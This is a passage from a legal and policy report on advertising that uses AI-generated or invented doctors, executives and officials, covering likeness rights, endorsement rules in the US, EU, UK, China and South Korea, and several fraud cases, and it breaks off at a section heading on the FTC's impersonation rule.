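A proposed federal law, the NO FAKES Act, could reach further. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, writes that the bill would create a new intellectual property right for every individual and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*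 (2026).

Blackburn's bill then stalled. On 30 September, the day Newsom signed SB 1111, she asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, though he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he cited free speech, including the risk to satire like *The Onion*'s and to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill targets scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Both can be right, since a bill that stops scammers from cloning a real cardiologist may also restrict parody. Neither argument applies to invented cardiologists, because the bill doesn't cover them.

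Denmark's government wants to protect likenesses through copyright law. Its 2025 draft, translated in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), covers imitations of all natural persons, including foreigners. Sharing an imitation would require the consent of the person imitated, and the protection would last until 50 years after death, according to a note from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The draft also aims to give victims a legal basis for using the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act, which would help a doctor who finds a video but can't find the seller.

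Two planned starting dates, in March and July 2026, passed without a law. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a bill on 8 October, and B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the New Year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) notes that parliament still had to approve it. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire and parody would stay legal unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe admits that courts will find this distinction hard to make.

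Some lawyers doubt that copyright is the right way to protect a person's likeness. *Copyright or personality rights* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) critically examines Denmark's choice to use it. Personality rights, the alternative in the title, protect a person's identity and dignity. Copyright mostly covers things that people sell and license, so it is a familiar tool for performers but an odd one for a cardiologist who never wants to license her face.

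The strictest consent rules come from doctors themselves. AMA's *AI-Generated Deepfakes* sets out seven principles that the American Medical Association, a national doctors' organisation, published in March 2026:

1. A physician's name, image, voice and digital replicas are protected interests, and employers don't acquire them by employing the physician.
2. The law should prohibit AI content that uses a physician's identity without consent and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient.
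3. Consent must be informed, opt-in and revocable.
4. Content depicting a physician needs a clear label and a watermark.
5. Platforms, hospitals and AI vendors share responsibility for preventing impersonation.
6. Physicians need workable ways to report misuse and get it removed.
7. None of this should put undue administrative work on physicians.

The third principle of the American Medical Association's framework requires consent to specify how an identity is used, where it appears, for what purpose and for how long. Advertisers have a duty to verify this consent, which can't come from an employment contract, general terms of service or a blanket media release. The principles are only guidelines so far. In *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* (Kathuria Narang, 2026), the association's policy director, Shannon Curtis, says the aim is to turn them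 into legal obligations. The association also backs the NO FAKES Act.

### The actor behind a stock avatar

The actor behind a stock avatar consents by signing a licence, which typically sets a fee and a period and may exclude some uses. The licence doesn't normally let the actor approve customers' scripts, because seeking approval for every video would remove most of the convenience of using a stock library.

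In October 2024 the Guardian reported that avatars from Synthesia had appeared in videos praising Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. One of the faces also appeared on X as "Archie", the chief executive of a cryptocurrency platform. Connor Yeates, a British actor whose avatar promoted Traoré, had signed a three-year contract in 2022 for about £4,000. Another British actor, Dan Dewhirst, found his avatar in pro-government propaganda in Venezuela.

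Agence France-Presse reported in April 2025 that the South Korean actor Simon Lee had seen his avatar on TikTok and Instagram, posing as a gynaecologist and a surgeon and recommending dubious cures. Lee regarded the videos as a scam, but the terms of his contract prevented him from getting them removed.

When a customer misuses an actor's avatar, the actor bears most of the reputational harm. The customer is usually anonymous, and the provider can close the customer's account and carry on. But friends, casting directors and strangers recognise the actor, who has no easy way to show that the words weren't his. His fee doesn't rise with the damage, since nobody knows at signing what the avatar will be made to endorse.

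California's publicity law helps these actors less than it helps a cloned doctor, because it applies to uses without consent and the actors gave some consent. The dispute is then about the scope of the contract, such as whether a man who licensed his face for marketing videos agreed to be presented as a gynaecologist. Jasnow, in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law*, describes a 2024 statute, AB 2602, as setting stricter consent requirements for contracts on an actor's digital replica. A clause can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

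The statute applies only if a clause is vague and the actor had no representative, so a vague clause can survive if the actor had a lawyer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treats either defect as enough. The statute also covers only replicas that replace work the actor would otherwise have done in person, and a provider could argue that nobody would have hired Lee to play that gynaecologist. Bargaining seldom fixes these gaps because aspiring actors and models routinely sign long-term or perpetual licences as a condition of getting work, according to the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, whom the committee quotes.

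Applying the American Medical Association's standard to actors would solve much of the problem. But the standard requires consent to a specific purpose, so providers would have to ask actors about each new kind of use, which might end the stock library as a business. A less burdensome option is a contract that lists the roles an avatar may never play, including doctors and public officials. Providers could then enforce the list for everyone in the library.

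An actor's consent, however complete, does not make the character's credentials real. Lee could license his face, but he had no medical qualification, so the gynaecologist would still have been fake even if Lee had read and approved every word.

### A face that belongs to nobody

When software generates a face that belongs to no real person, there is no one whose consent is needed. Section 3344 protects "another's" likeness, the Danish draft covers natural persons, and NO FAKES covers replicas of an individual, so none of them applies to Dr L, the AI-generated woman in the antifungal ads. Some newer laws do cover synthetic performers. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) describes SB 1050, which requires disclosure, rather than consent, for ads that prominently feature one.

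Dr L would still not be a doctor if everyone whose photographs trained the generator had given permission. Those people may have a fair complaint about how the company built its model, but none of them appears in the video telling viewers which pills to take.

Likeness laws give sellers a reason to invent a doctor instead of cloning a real one. Cloning a real doctor risks a lawsuit, a takedown request and, in California, a criminal charge. An invented doctor avoids all three and may persuade nearly as well if viewers wouldn't have recognised the real one. Stronger likeness laws should push some sellers from cloned doctors to invented ones, though nobody has measured how many. Providers' consent checks on custom avatars should have the same effect, because a seller can avoid them by typing a description.

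An invented face may still look like a real person. Suppose that one adult in a million resembles Dr L closely enough to confuse an acquaintance. The United States has about 260 million adults, so roughly 260 of them would match. It has about a million doctors, so on average one of the matches would be a doctor. The true rate could be far higher or lower, but a video with millions of views will sometimes reach that doctor's patients. Resemblance can also come from the training data. Webster and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Person (Probably) Exists* that some faces from an older type of image generator shared an identity with people in the images it was trained on.

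A real doctor who happens to resemble an AI-generated one has a weak claim at first. In California, the face might well meet the "readily identifiable" test, which doesn't depend on the maker's intent. But the seller must also have used the likeness "knowingly", which is not the case if the seller has never heard of the doctor. The criminal provision requires intent to impersonate. The doctor's claim should get stronger once she sends the seller a photograph of herself, because continuing to run the ad after that looks much more like knowing use. This is a reading of the text that courts have not yet tested on a generated face.

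Older look-alike cases mostly involved deliberate copying. In 1984 a New York court stopped Christian Dior from running an ad with a model hired because she looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. English libel law has also dealt with accidental matches. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic story about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones. A barrister of that name sued, and friends testified that they had taken the story to be about him. He kept his £1,750 in damages, although the paper said it had invented the character.

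In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a woman sued over a newspaper ad for a pornographic website that showed a model who closely resembled her. The judge accepted that people who knew her might think the model was her, but rejected the claim because publishers can't check every photograph against everyone it might resemble. The same reasoning would help a provider with millions of generated faces, but it is weaker now than in 2001 because face-matching software could at least compare new faces with a list of well-known doctors and officials.

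Names are easier to check than faces. The real doctor whose name resembles Claire Whitmore's could not have stopped the channel from choosing that name, but anyone who searched for it before the first upload would have found her, as commenters later did.

### "Everyone depicted agreed"

Providers that rely on consent have an argument available, which is seldom spelled out in full. It runs roughly like this:

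1. Everyone depicted in the video agreed to it.
2. A video doesn't wrong the people who agreed to it.
3. A video can wrong only the people it depicts.
4. So the video wrongs nobody and is acceptable.

The first premise, that everyone shown has consented, is true when a doctor has approved her own avatar and its script. With a stock avatar, the actor has agreed to the use of their face but usually not to the role. With a generated face, the premise is true only because there is no real person to ask. A rule built on this premise would allow every video with an invented doctor, whatever the doctor says.

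The second premise is mostly sound, provided that the consent was specific. Lee's wasn't.

Only the third premise fails. Dr Whitmore's videos harmed the diabetic who halved his blood pressure pills on her advice, but he isn't in them, and nobody on screen could have consented to that harm on his behalf. If a licensed cardiologist approved an avatar of herself reading an invented study, her consent would remove her own complaint but not the viewer's.

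A defender could give up the third premise and argue for a division of labour. Providers would check consent, because they can see whether there is a signature, and regulators, platforms and courts would decide whether an ad is misleading, because they can hear evidence about the product. This argument is much better, since a video company is badly placed to judge whether a gel cures toenail fungus. But the company can notice, without judging the gel, that a script begins "I'm Dr L" and that the AI-generated presenter has no medical degree. If it checks only for consent, an invented doctor reaches the platform without any check.

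The argument also leaves out the medical profession. A white coat persuades viewers partly because real doctors train for years, hold licences and can lose them. A seller who puts the coat on an invented face uses that reputation without having earned it. Each fake that people discover may plausibly make them a little less ready to believe a real doctor, though there is little evidence of this effect. No individual doctor can sue over this loss of trust, because likeness law protects people one at a time. Under Section 3344, even people in a group photograph can claim only if they appear as individuals and not solely as members of a group.

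The American Medical Association's principles have the same gap in places. The reasonable-patient test in their ban on deceptive impersonation applies only when a real physician's identity is used without consent. One line under the fifth principle is broader, calling for "prohibiting the use of health professional titles by AI-generated content". That would cover Dr L, but read literally it would also stop a consenting doctor's avatar from using the title "Dr" and a hospital's accurate explainer from introducing its presenter as a nurse. The association can hardly want all of that, since Henry reports in *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem* that its policy recognises the technology's benefits for medical education and patient engagement.

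A profession's claim also needs limits, because doctors could otherwise use it to protect themselves from criticism. A drama about a greedy surgeon may damage the standing of surgeons more than an ad in which an AI-generated surgeon sells gel pens, but surgeons have no right to a flattering portrait. They can fairly object only when someone falsely presents a person as a member of the profession so that the public will rely on that person.

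## False credentials and invented medical endorsements

An ad carries an implied endorsement when it gives the impression, without saying so outright, that someone with relevant knowledge vouches for the product. A doctor's presence, for example, suggests that a person with medical training has judged the product worth buying. Endorsement law protects the people who rely on that impression, so it can apply to an invented doctor even though no one on screen has a claim under likeness law.

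### How a true script can deceive

Suppose a seller has a good antifungal gel and writes a script for an AI-generated dermatologist, but nobody with medical training looks at the gel. The dermatologist accurately explains that the gel contains a well-tested drug and works best on clean, dry skin, and that a damaged nail takes months to grow out. Many viewers will still assume that a dermatologist compared the gel with the alternatives and chose this one, at some risk to her reputation if it didn't work.

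Buyers have grounds for complaint even if the gel works. They may have paid several times the pharmacy price for the same drug, or skipped the appointment at which a real doctor would have seen that the nail had something other than fungus. They also based their decision on a medical judgement that nobody had made.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection in 1965, in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*. A television ad had seemed to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean after a shaving cream softened it, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Even assuming the cream could do this to real sandpaper, the Court found the ad deceptive because viewers believed they were seeing proof. It compared the trick to a false testimonial from a respected source, since in both cases the seller tells people they can rely on something besides his own word.

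The Court did not object to props in general. An advertiser may film mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, as long as the ad doesn't present the potato as proof of how creamy the ice cream is. By the same reasoning, a generated doctor who walks down a corridor in an ad for hospital insurance is just a prop. She becomes a problem when the ad gives viewers reason to think she has assessed the product.

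### What makes an implied endorsement unlawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its policy on deception and its guidance on endorsements together give a test with four elements:

1. The ad creates the impression that someone other than the seller holds a favourable view of the product.
2. That impression is false, because the endorser doesn't exist, lacks the expertise shown, or never assessed the product.
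3. The ad is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
4. The false impression is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorser as a party that "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution, so the endorser doesn't need to exist. The guides exclude obvious fiction, such as two shoppers chatting about detergent in a commercial, and announcers whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson. A generated presenter who says "our new gel" and claims no qualifications would probably count as a spokesperson. The man in blue in the antifungal ads answers an interviewer's questions as an outside expert, so his advice is an endorsement.

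The guides require an expert endorser to have the expertise that the ad claims or implies, and to have used it to examine the product about as thoroughly as other experts would. An invented doctor meets neither requirement. A real doctor could also mislead viewers. Calling someone who praises a hearing aid "a doctor" implies that they know about hearing, which may be false if they work in an unrelated field.

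The guides already address an invented authority in an example where a maker of car parts advertises the approval of the "American Institute of Science". If the maker set up the institute itself, the endorsement is deceptive, because consumers would infer from the name that an independent body had tested the parts. An invented dermatologist misleads consumers in the same way, except that they infer independence from a person's title and white coat.

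A harder case is a generated doctor who passes on a real doctor's opinion. Suppose a licensed dermatologist tests the gel and approves every word of the ad but prefers not to appear. Under the guides, an ad using a stand-in is deceptive if the stand-in gives viewers a false idea of something important about the real endorser. A generated dermatologist speaking for a real one might pass that test. But if the seller gives the generated dermatologist an invented name, a viewer who looks up the licence will find nothing, and the ad has misrepresented who vouches for the gel. A seller using this approach should name the real dermatologist.

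What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. When an ad targets older people, the FTC judges its disclosures from the point of view of that group, including people with weaker sight, hearing or memory. Materiality is seldom hard to show, because experts persuade people more than other sources do, and a seller who chooses a doctor over an ordinary presenter presumably expects the choice to matter.

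Undisclosed payment can also make an expert's endorsement deceptive. Viewers expect a company to pay a physician for appearing in a television ad, but the ad must disclose if she gets a share of the sales or of the business, because viewers don't expect that. An invented doctor has a much closer tie to the seller, who made up her career and opinions.

The guides make the advertiser responsible for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser isn't liable. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may also be liable if they knew or should have known of the deception. But the guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. In a lawsuit, the FTC would still have to prove that the ad broke the underlying statute.

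### From cigarette doctors to "actor portrayal"

Advertisers were inventing doctors long before AI. In 1930, Lucky Strike advertised that 20,679 physicians found the brand "less irritating". Its advertising agency had sent doctors free cigarettes along with the question. From 1946, R. J. Reynolds ran the slogan "More doctors smoke Camels than any other cigarette", based on surveys of doctors, many of whom had received free Camels. The physicians pictured in the ads were mostly models, partly because the profession disapproved of doctors who advertised. Even if the survey figures had been sound, smokers could have wrongly concluded that doctors thought Camels were safe.

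In the late 1950s, American broadcasters began to restrict actors playing doctors in ads. Their trade association's television code required statements by physicians, dentists or nurses in dramatised ads to come from real members of those professions. The association dropped the code in the early 1980s after an antitrust case about its limits on advertising time, and the networks continued with their own standards.

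In the 1980s, commercials for the cough syrup Vicks Formula 44 featured soap-opera actors who told viewers, "I'm not a doctor, but I play one on TV." The disclaimer was true, but it also helped sell the syrup by reminding viewers of a TV doctor they liked just before the actor recommended it.

Drug companies tightened their rules after Pfizer withdrew its ads with Robert Jarvik in 2008. Jarvik, who had helped develop an artificial heart, promoted the cholesterol drug Lipitor. He had a medical degree but no licence to practise. Later that year the industry's trade association, PhRMA, revised its voluntary principles. Under the revised principles, a company that uses an actor to play a health professional should say so in the ad, which is why American drug commercials carry small "actor portrayal" notices. Viewers can learn from such a notice that the person on screen isn't a doctor, but not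 whether any doctor holds the opinion the actor expresses.

### Rules that apply with or without AI

The FTC also has a binding rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024. It prohibits a business from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents that the person giving it exists. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to companies suspected of breaking the rule, mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Courts decide how to count the violations and may set much lower amounts.

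The rule covers testimonials from consumers and celebrities but has no category for experts, so it may not apply to Dr L, the invented woman in some of the antifungal ads. It does cover a generated doctor who claims to have cured her own toenails with the pen, because she is posing as a user. Whether it covers a doctor who only recommends the pen is less clear. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that a consumer is anyone who "purchased, used, or otherwise had experience with" a product. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a doctor who claims to have given the pen to thousands of patients has had experience with it, but a seller could reply that nobody would call a prescribing doctor a consumer.

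An early draft of the rule would have banned testimonials by anyone who "does not exist". The FTC added the requirement of a material misrepresentation because the draft could have prohibited virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media, even when they deceive nobody. It also confirmed that the rule allows actors to portray real people who gave testimonials. So the rule targets the false belief that a real customer is speaking, and sellers can still use an artificial face.

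California appears to have a stricter rule for actors in health ads. The California Senate's *SB 1146 (Gonzalez) AI Health Advertisement Transparency Act*, a fact sheet for a bill on labelling AI-made health ads, cites a state regulation, section 9823, as requiring health ads to specify that a performer is an actor and not the health professional involved. But the section belongs to the rules of the state's Department of Industrial Relations, which runs the workers' compensation system, and it may apply only to advertising in that field rather than to all health ads.

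European law is simpler for medicines. Under Article 90 of the EU's 2001 directive on medicines, advertising to the public may not refer to a recommendation by scientists, health professionals or celebrities whose fame could encourage people to take the product. The ban covers even real doctors giving honest opinions. Arguing that an invented doctor isn't a health professional would help a seller little, because the seller would be admitting that the doctor is fake, and the directive also forbids misleading advertising of medicines.

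Synthetic doctors mostly sell supplements, which EU law normally treats as food. The EU's 2006 regulation on health claims bans claims that refer to recommendations by individual doctors or health professionals. These rules cover most of what such figures sell, but not every gadget, cosmetic or wellness app.

The UK code for non-broadcast advertising, which covers social media, has similar bans. Advertisers may not use health professionals or celebrities to endorse medicines, and health claims for foods and supplements may not refer to an individual health professional's recommendation. In 2019 the Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, ruled that a British influencer who had promoted a sleep aid on Instagram counted as a celebrity under the code. She had about 32,000 followers, fewer than many invented doctors have.

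The UK code also requires advertisers of any product to hold evidence that an endorsement is genuine, and contact details for the person who gave it, unless the endorsement is obviously fictitious. This requirement is easy to enforce because a seller can't supply contact details for Dr L, and nobody has to work out what viewers inferred from her coat.

British law offers more protection against videos that clone a real doctor than against those that invent one. *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on the AI videos that Full Fact found, lists privacy, passing off and defamation among the legal rights involved. All three require a real person with an identity or reputation to protect, so only consumer protection law and the advertising rules apply to an invented doctor.

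| Rule | Products covered | Real doctor who has assessed the product | Invented doctor shown as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC endorsement guides | All | Allowed | Deceptive |
| FTC reviews and testimonials rule | All | Allowed | Banned if the doctor claims to have used the product, otherwise arguable |
| EU medicines directive | Medicines | Banned | Banned |
| EU health claims regulation | Food and supplements | Banned | Banned |
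| UK advertising code | All, with stricter rules for medicines and food | Banned for medicines and for health claims about food | Banned |

A general ban on professional endorsements prevents real specialists from recommending good medicines to the public in ads. It also makes thousands of videos easier to review, because the reviewer only has to notice that a doctor is recommending a medicine. Under the American approach, someone has to find out whether the doctor exists and what she examined.

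### Rules aimed at AI

Licensing laws generally forbid people without a medical licence from calling themselves doctors. A seller who uses an AI-generated doctor in a video can comply with the letter of such a law, because the seller never claims to be a doctor and the figure that does isn't a person who can be prosecuted.

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses part of this problem. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) explains that the law covers companies that develop or deploy AI. They may not use certain terms, letters or phrases in the AI's advertising or functionality to falsely indicate that it holds a healthcare licence, or to indicate that a licensed person is providing its advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

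AB 489 most clearly covers a chatbot that introduces itself as a nurse, and how far it covers video ads is uncertain. A seller who uses a generated doctor to advise people about their toenails is arguably deploying AI whose advice seems to come from a licensed person. The seller could answer that the ad is a finished video and that it is selling only a pen. The software provider could say that its software merely pronounced the title in a customer's script. AB 489's wording is also about language, so it applies much more easily to "Dr L" and "MD" than to a silent woman with a stethoscope.

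China relies mainly on its advertising law, which already bars spokespersons from recommending medicines, medical devices, medical treatment or health foods. A seller might argue that a generated figure isn't a spokesperson, since the law defines one as a person or organisation other than the advertiser. That argument is weaker under the rules for reviewing ads for medicines, medical devices and health foods, in force since 2020. They forbid ads from using the name or image of doctors, pharmacists, experts or patients as a recommendation, and an ad that shows an invented doctor uses the image of a doctor.

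In April 2025, China's internet regulator also started a campaign against the misuse of AI, including the use of face-swapping and voice cloning to pose as experts, business leaders or celebrities. That year, Beijing's market regulator penalised a company whose video used AI to show a well-known television presenter promoting fish oil as a remedy for ailments such as dizziness. The presenter was a real person, so the case is closer to a cloned doctor than an invented one. But the regulator pursued it as false advertising, which doesn't require the impersonation of a real person.

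South Korea has addressed invented experts more directly. Its food advertising rules already banned claims that a doctor, pharmacist or professor recommends a product. In December 2025 the government announced a plan against deceptive AI advertising, which would make clear that ads in which AI-generated doctors or other experts recommend food or medical products count as deceiving consumers. The plan also included labels for AI-generated ads and damages of up to five times the loss against people who knowingly spread false information.

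### Enforcement

American enforcement of the reviews rule has concentrated on businesses that fake their own reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a complaint seeking civil penalties under the rule against Premium Home Service. Illinois added claims under state consumer laws, and Minnesota's attorney general sued separately. The case does not involve doctors or AI, but it shows that federal and state authorities will sue over fake reviews.

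The FTC has become more lenient with companies that only supply the tool. Its main case concerned Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed product reviews from very little input. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the FTC's complaint argued that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the tool also had lawful uses and that nobody alleged Rytr knew of the deception.

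Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency set the order aside. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan and found that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation. The report appeared on 22 December, the same date as the FTC's template for warning letters to businesses suspected of using fake reviews, which the software of the company freed from the order could write.

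According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, a business is currently liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use its product unlawfully. This standard protects providers of general video software fairly well. The protection should weaken if an investigator sends a provider videos made with its software in which the same invented doctor sells an unregistered medicine, and the provider keeps the account open. A provider that advertises ready-made doctors for supplement ads would be even more exposed, because its own advertising describes the deceptive use.

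The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own regulator, has taken a firmer view of the ads. Founded in 1971, it reviews whether ads are truthful, and companies comply with its decisions voluntarily. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026), written by an attorney at the division, set out its approach on 9 June. Protzmann writes that a synthetic performer may mislead if consumers reasonably take it for a real person whose endorsement rests on experience. If the ad's central deception is a human endorsement that doesn't exist, an "AI-generated" label is not enough, because the claim is still untrue.

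In August, MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quoted a vice president of the division, who said that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". A generated customer's claim that a cream cleared up her own skin is therefore false. The avatar's inexperience matters only when viewers think they are hearing from someone who has tried the product, so a cartoon tiger can advertise cereal without misleading them. An avatar can also speak for a real customer, as an actor can, if the customer said roughly the same thing.

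The vice president was talking about using products, but the same reasoning applies to assessing them, which is what a doctor's endorsement mostly rests on. Dr L can't have used or examined the antifungal pen. The division's practical weakness is that it depends on cooperation. A large brand has reasons to accept its decisions, including the risk that the division will refer the case to the FTC. The seller of the antifungal pen gives no postal address and would probably ignore the division.

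## Invented executives and officials

A generated chief executive who praises his own company's product is not an endorser in the FTC's sense, because viewers expect him to speak for the seller rather than give an independent opinion. The title also requires no license, and even the owner of a one-person web shop can use it. But presenting someone as chief executive is still a factual claim that this person runs the company and answers for what it does.

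Viewers who see a police officer, or someone from Medicare (the American health insurance programme for older people), assume that a public authority is behind the message. Some will also assume that the authority can penalise them for ignoring it.

### Chief executives who never existed

In April 2023 California's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), ordered Maxpread Technologies to stop selling investments. Maxpread claimed to trade cryptocurrencies with AI and promised returns of at least 0.6% a day. According to the DFPI (2023), the company paid supposed profits to some investors out of other investors' money, and used an AI-generated avatar reciting a script to mislead people about who its chief executive was. BehindMLM, a site that tracks pyramid schemes, quotes the order in *Maxpread Technologies securities fraud C&D from California*. The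 avatar introduced itself on YouTube as "Michael Vanes" and promoted the profits. It appeared about a week before the order, and the company had previously presented a different man as its owner.

On the same day, the DFPI took action against Harvest Keeper, which had hired a human actor to play its fictitious chief executive. Harvest Keeper promised a fixed return of 4.81% a day, which would turn $1,000 into about $28 billion in a year if reinvested. The chief executive's role was to reassure investors who hadn't worked out how implausible that was. The regulator accused both companies of misrepresentation under the state's ordinary securities law, which applies whether a company uses an actor or an avatar. It later issued an order against another crypto scheme, Fintoch. BehindMLM's *Fintoch desist and refrain fraud order from California* quotes the regulator's finding that Fintoch's chief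 executive and chairman "never existed" and that actors had played both.

HyperVerse, a much bigger crypto scheme, launched in late 2021 under a chief executive named Steven Reece Lewis. Fortune (2024) reported on a Guardian investigation in which Cambridge University, Goldman Sachs and Adobe, all named in his biography, had no evidence of dealings with him. The launch also featured messages of support from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Chuck Norris. PC Gamer's *Fake crypto CEO that fronted $1.3 billion rug-pull exposed as jobbing actor* suggests that the company bought these through Cameo, a service that sells personalised celebrity videos.

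The Guardian then found the man on screen, Stephen Harrison, an Englishman living in Thailand. Cybercrime Magazine's *Freelance TV Presenter Paid To Pose As A Crypto CEO* (2024) reports that he received a free suit and about £4,000 over nine months, roughly what Connor Yeates got for licensing his face to Synthesia for three years. In Harrison's account, given in Spidell's *I’m not a CEO, I just play one on TV*, he took the job as a "corporate presenter", which his agent described as acting a role to represent a business. He says the scripts made him suspicious, but he searched online, found nothing alarming and carried on. The videos called him chief executive and gave him two degrees he didn't have. Investors lost an estimated $1.3 billion. In January 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued a co-founder and a promoter over the scheme, but the evidence that the chief executive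 was invented comes from the Guardian's reporting and Harrison's admission.

Harrison's case only weakly supports the idea that human actors are a safeguard because they can refuse a part. Actors are more reliably useful as witnesses. Reporters could find Harrison, and he could tell them who had hired him and what he had been asked to say, but they could not interview Michael Vanes, who was AI-generated.

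More recent cases involve smaller businesses. In 2025 the BBC reported on online shops that used apparently AI-generated pictures of their supposed owners. One, a jewellery shop called C'est La Vie, claimed that a couple named Eileen and Patrick had run it in Birmingham for 29 years, but its returns address was in China. The pictures were stills, but for little extra money a seller could now make a video of the couple speaking.

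The harm an invented executive does to customers is less obvious than the harm to investors. Investors need to know who controls the money, but someone buying a ring may not care who owns the shop, as long as the ring is as described. The Birmingham couple mattered because shoppers were paying for a family craft business and expected to return a ring within Britain. A generated "founder" who only recites a company's slogan misleads people about much less. But if he personally guarantees a refund, no real person has made that promise, and general consumer law should treat it as false.

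An executive is easier to check than a doctor in one respect, because companies have to register. Since November 2025 British law has required new company directors to verify their identity, which an invented person can't do. But an advertiser doesn't have to put its registered director in its ads, and the British register doesn't record who is chief executive. A provider could still ask a customer to name the executive in the script and provide some proof that this person works there. Synthesia already has a rule on avatars that claim to be chief executives.

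### Companies that are open about it

Lu, the computer-generated face of the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, has advertised its goods for years and has millions of followers. The company presents her as a virtual character and doesn't claim that she runs the business, and customers know to take complaints about faulty goods to the retailer.

In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named a virtual humanoid called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Investors knew Tang Yu was virtual, but the announcement could still have misled them about who made the decisions. Company law limits the roles a virtual character can hold. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. An openly virtual chief executive is therefore acceptable in an ad if the company also makes clear which people are accountable.

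Whether people know that a character is artificial also depends on where they come across it. For a podcast in 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up staffed by AI agents, including a chief executive called Kyle Law. Listeners knew that Kyle was software, but people who found his LinkedIn profile might not have heard the podcast. Ratliff later wrote that LinkedIn had banned Kyle.

### Pretending to hold public office

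Section 912 of the federal criminal code, the main American law against false personation, punishes anyone who falsely pretends to be an officer or employee of the United States and then either acts as one or obtains something of value in that role. The maximum sentence is three years.

In *United States v. Barnow* (1915), a bookseller had pretended to be a government employee, and a lower court dismissed the charge because the job he claimed did not exist. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the law he was charged under protects the public from false claims of federal authority, whether or not the office or the officer is real. Likeness law, by contrast, offers no protection when a seller makes up the person.

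A seller who uses a generated officer could also argue that he presented the figure on screen as an officer, not himself. This argument looks weak in US federal law, which also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it directly. It has more force where the wording is narrower. In England and Wales, the Police Act 1996 makes it an offence to suggest falsely, with intent to deceive, that one is a police officer. A seller who generates a Sergeant Hughes to advertise door locks suggests this about Hughes, not himself, so prosecutors would probably turn to the general law of fraud.

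Laws on uniforms have the same difficulty because they usually punish wearing one, which a generated colonel does not physically do. In the United States, it is a crime to wear a military uniform without authority, with an exemption for actors in theatrical productions.

Laws on badges and seals apply better to video because they cover images. American law bans unauthorised images of federal badges and insignia, including close imitations, so a slightly garbled AI-generated badge may still break the law. It also bans displaying the presidential seal and certain other seals in a way that gives a false impression of government approval.

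The law that would be most useful against ads aimed at older people prohibits using the names and symbols of Medicare or Social Security (the American public pension system) in a way that falsely conveys official approval. A court or agency must ignore any disclaimer of government affiliation when deciding whether an ad breaks this law, so a seller who shows an AI-generated woman in front of the Medicare logo can't rely on a disclaimer in small print.

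China has the simplest rule. Its advertising law bans ads that use the name or image of state bodies or their staff, so it does not matter whether the official is real or invented, or whether a real official consents.

Nobody knows how often sellers use AI-generated officials. Harsher penalties may deter some sellers. A seller can also imply official backing without inventing a person, by copying a logo or writing "government-approved".

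Generated newsreaders raise the problem of invented officials only when they pose as an official source, for example by reading a fake health ministry announcement with the ministry's emblem on display. A made-up presenter on a made-up news channel may deceive viewers, but doesn't claim to speak for the state.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

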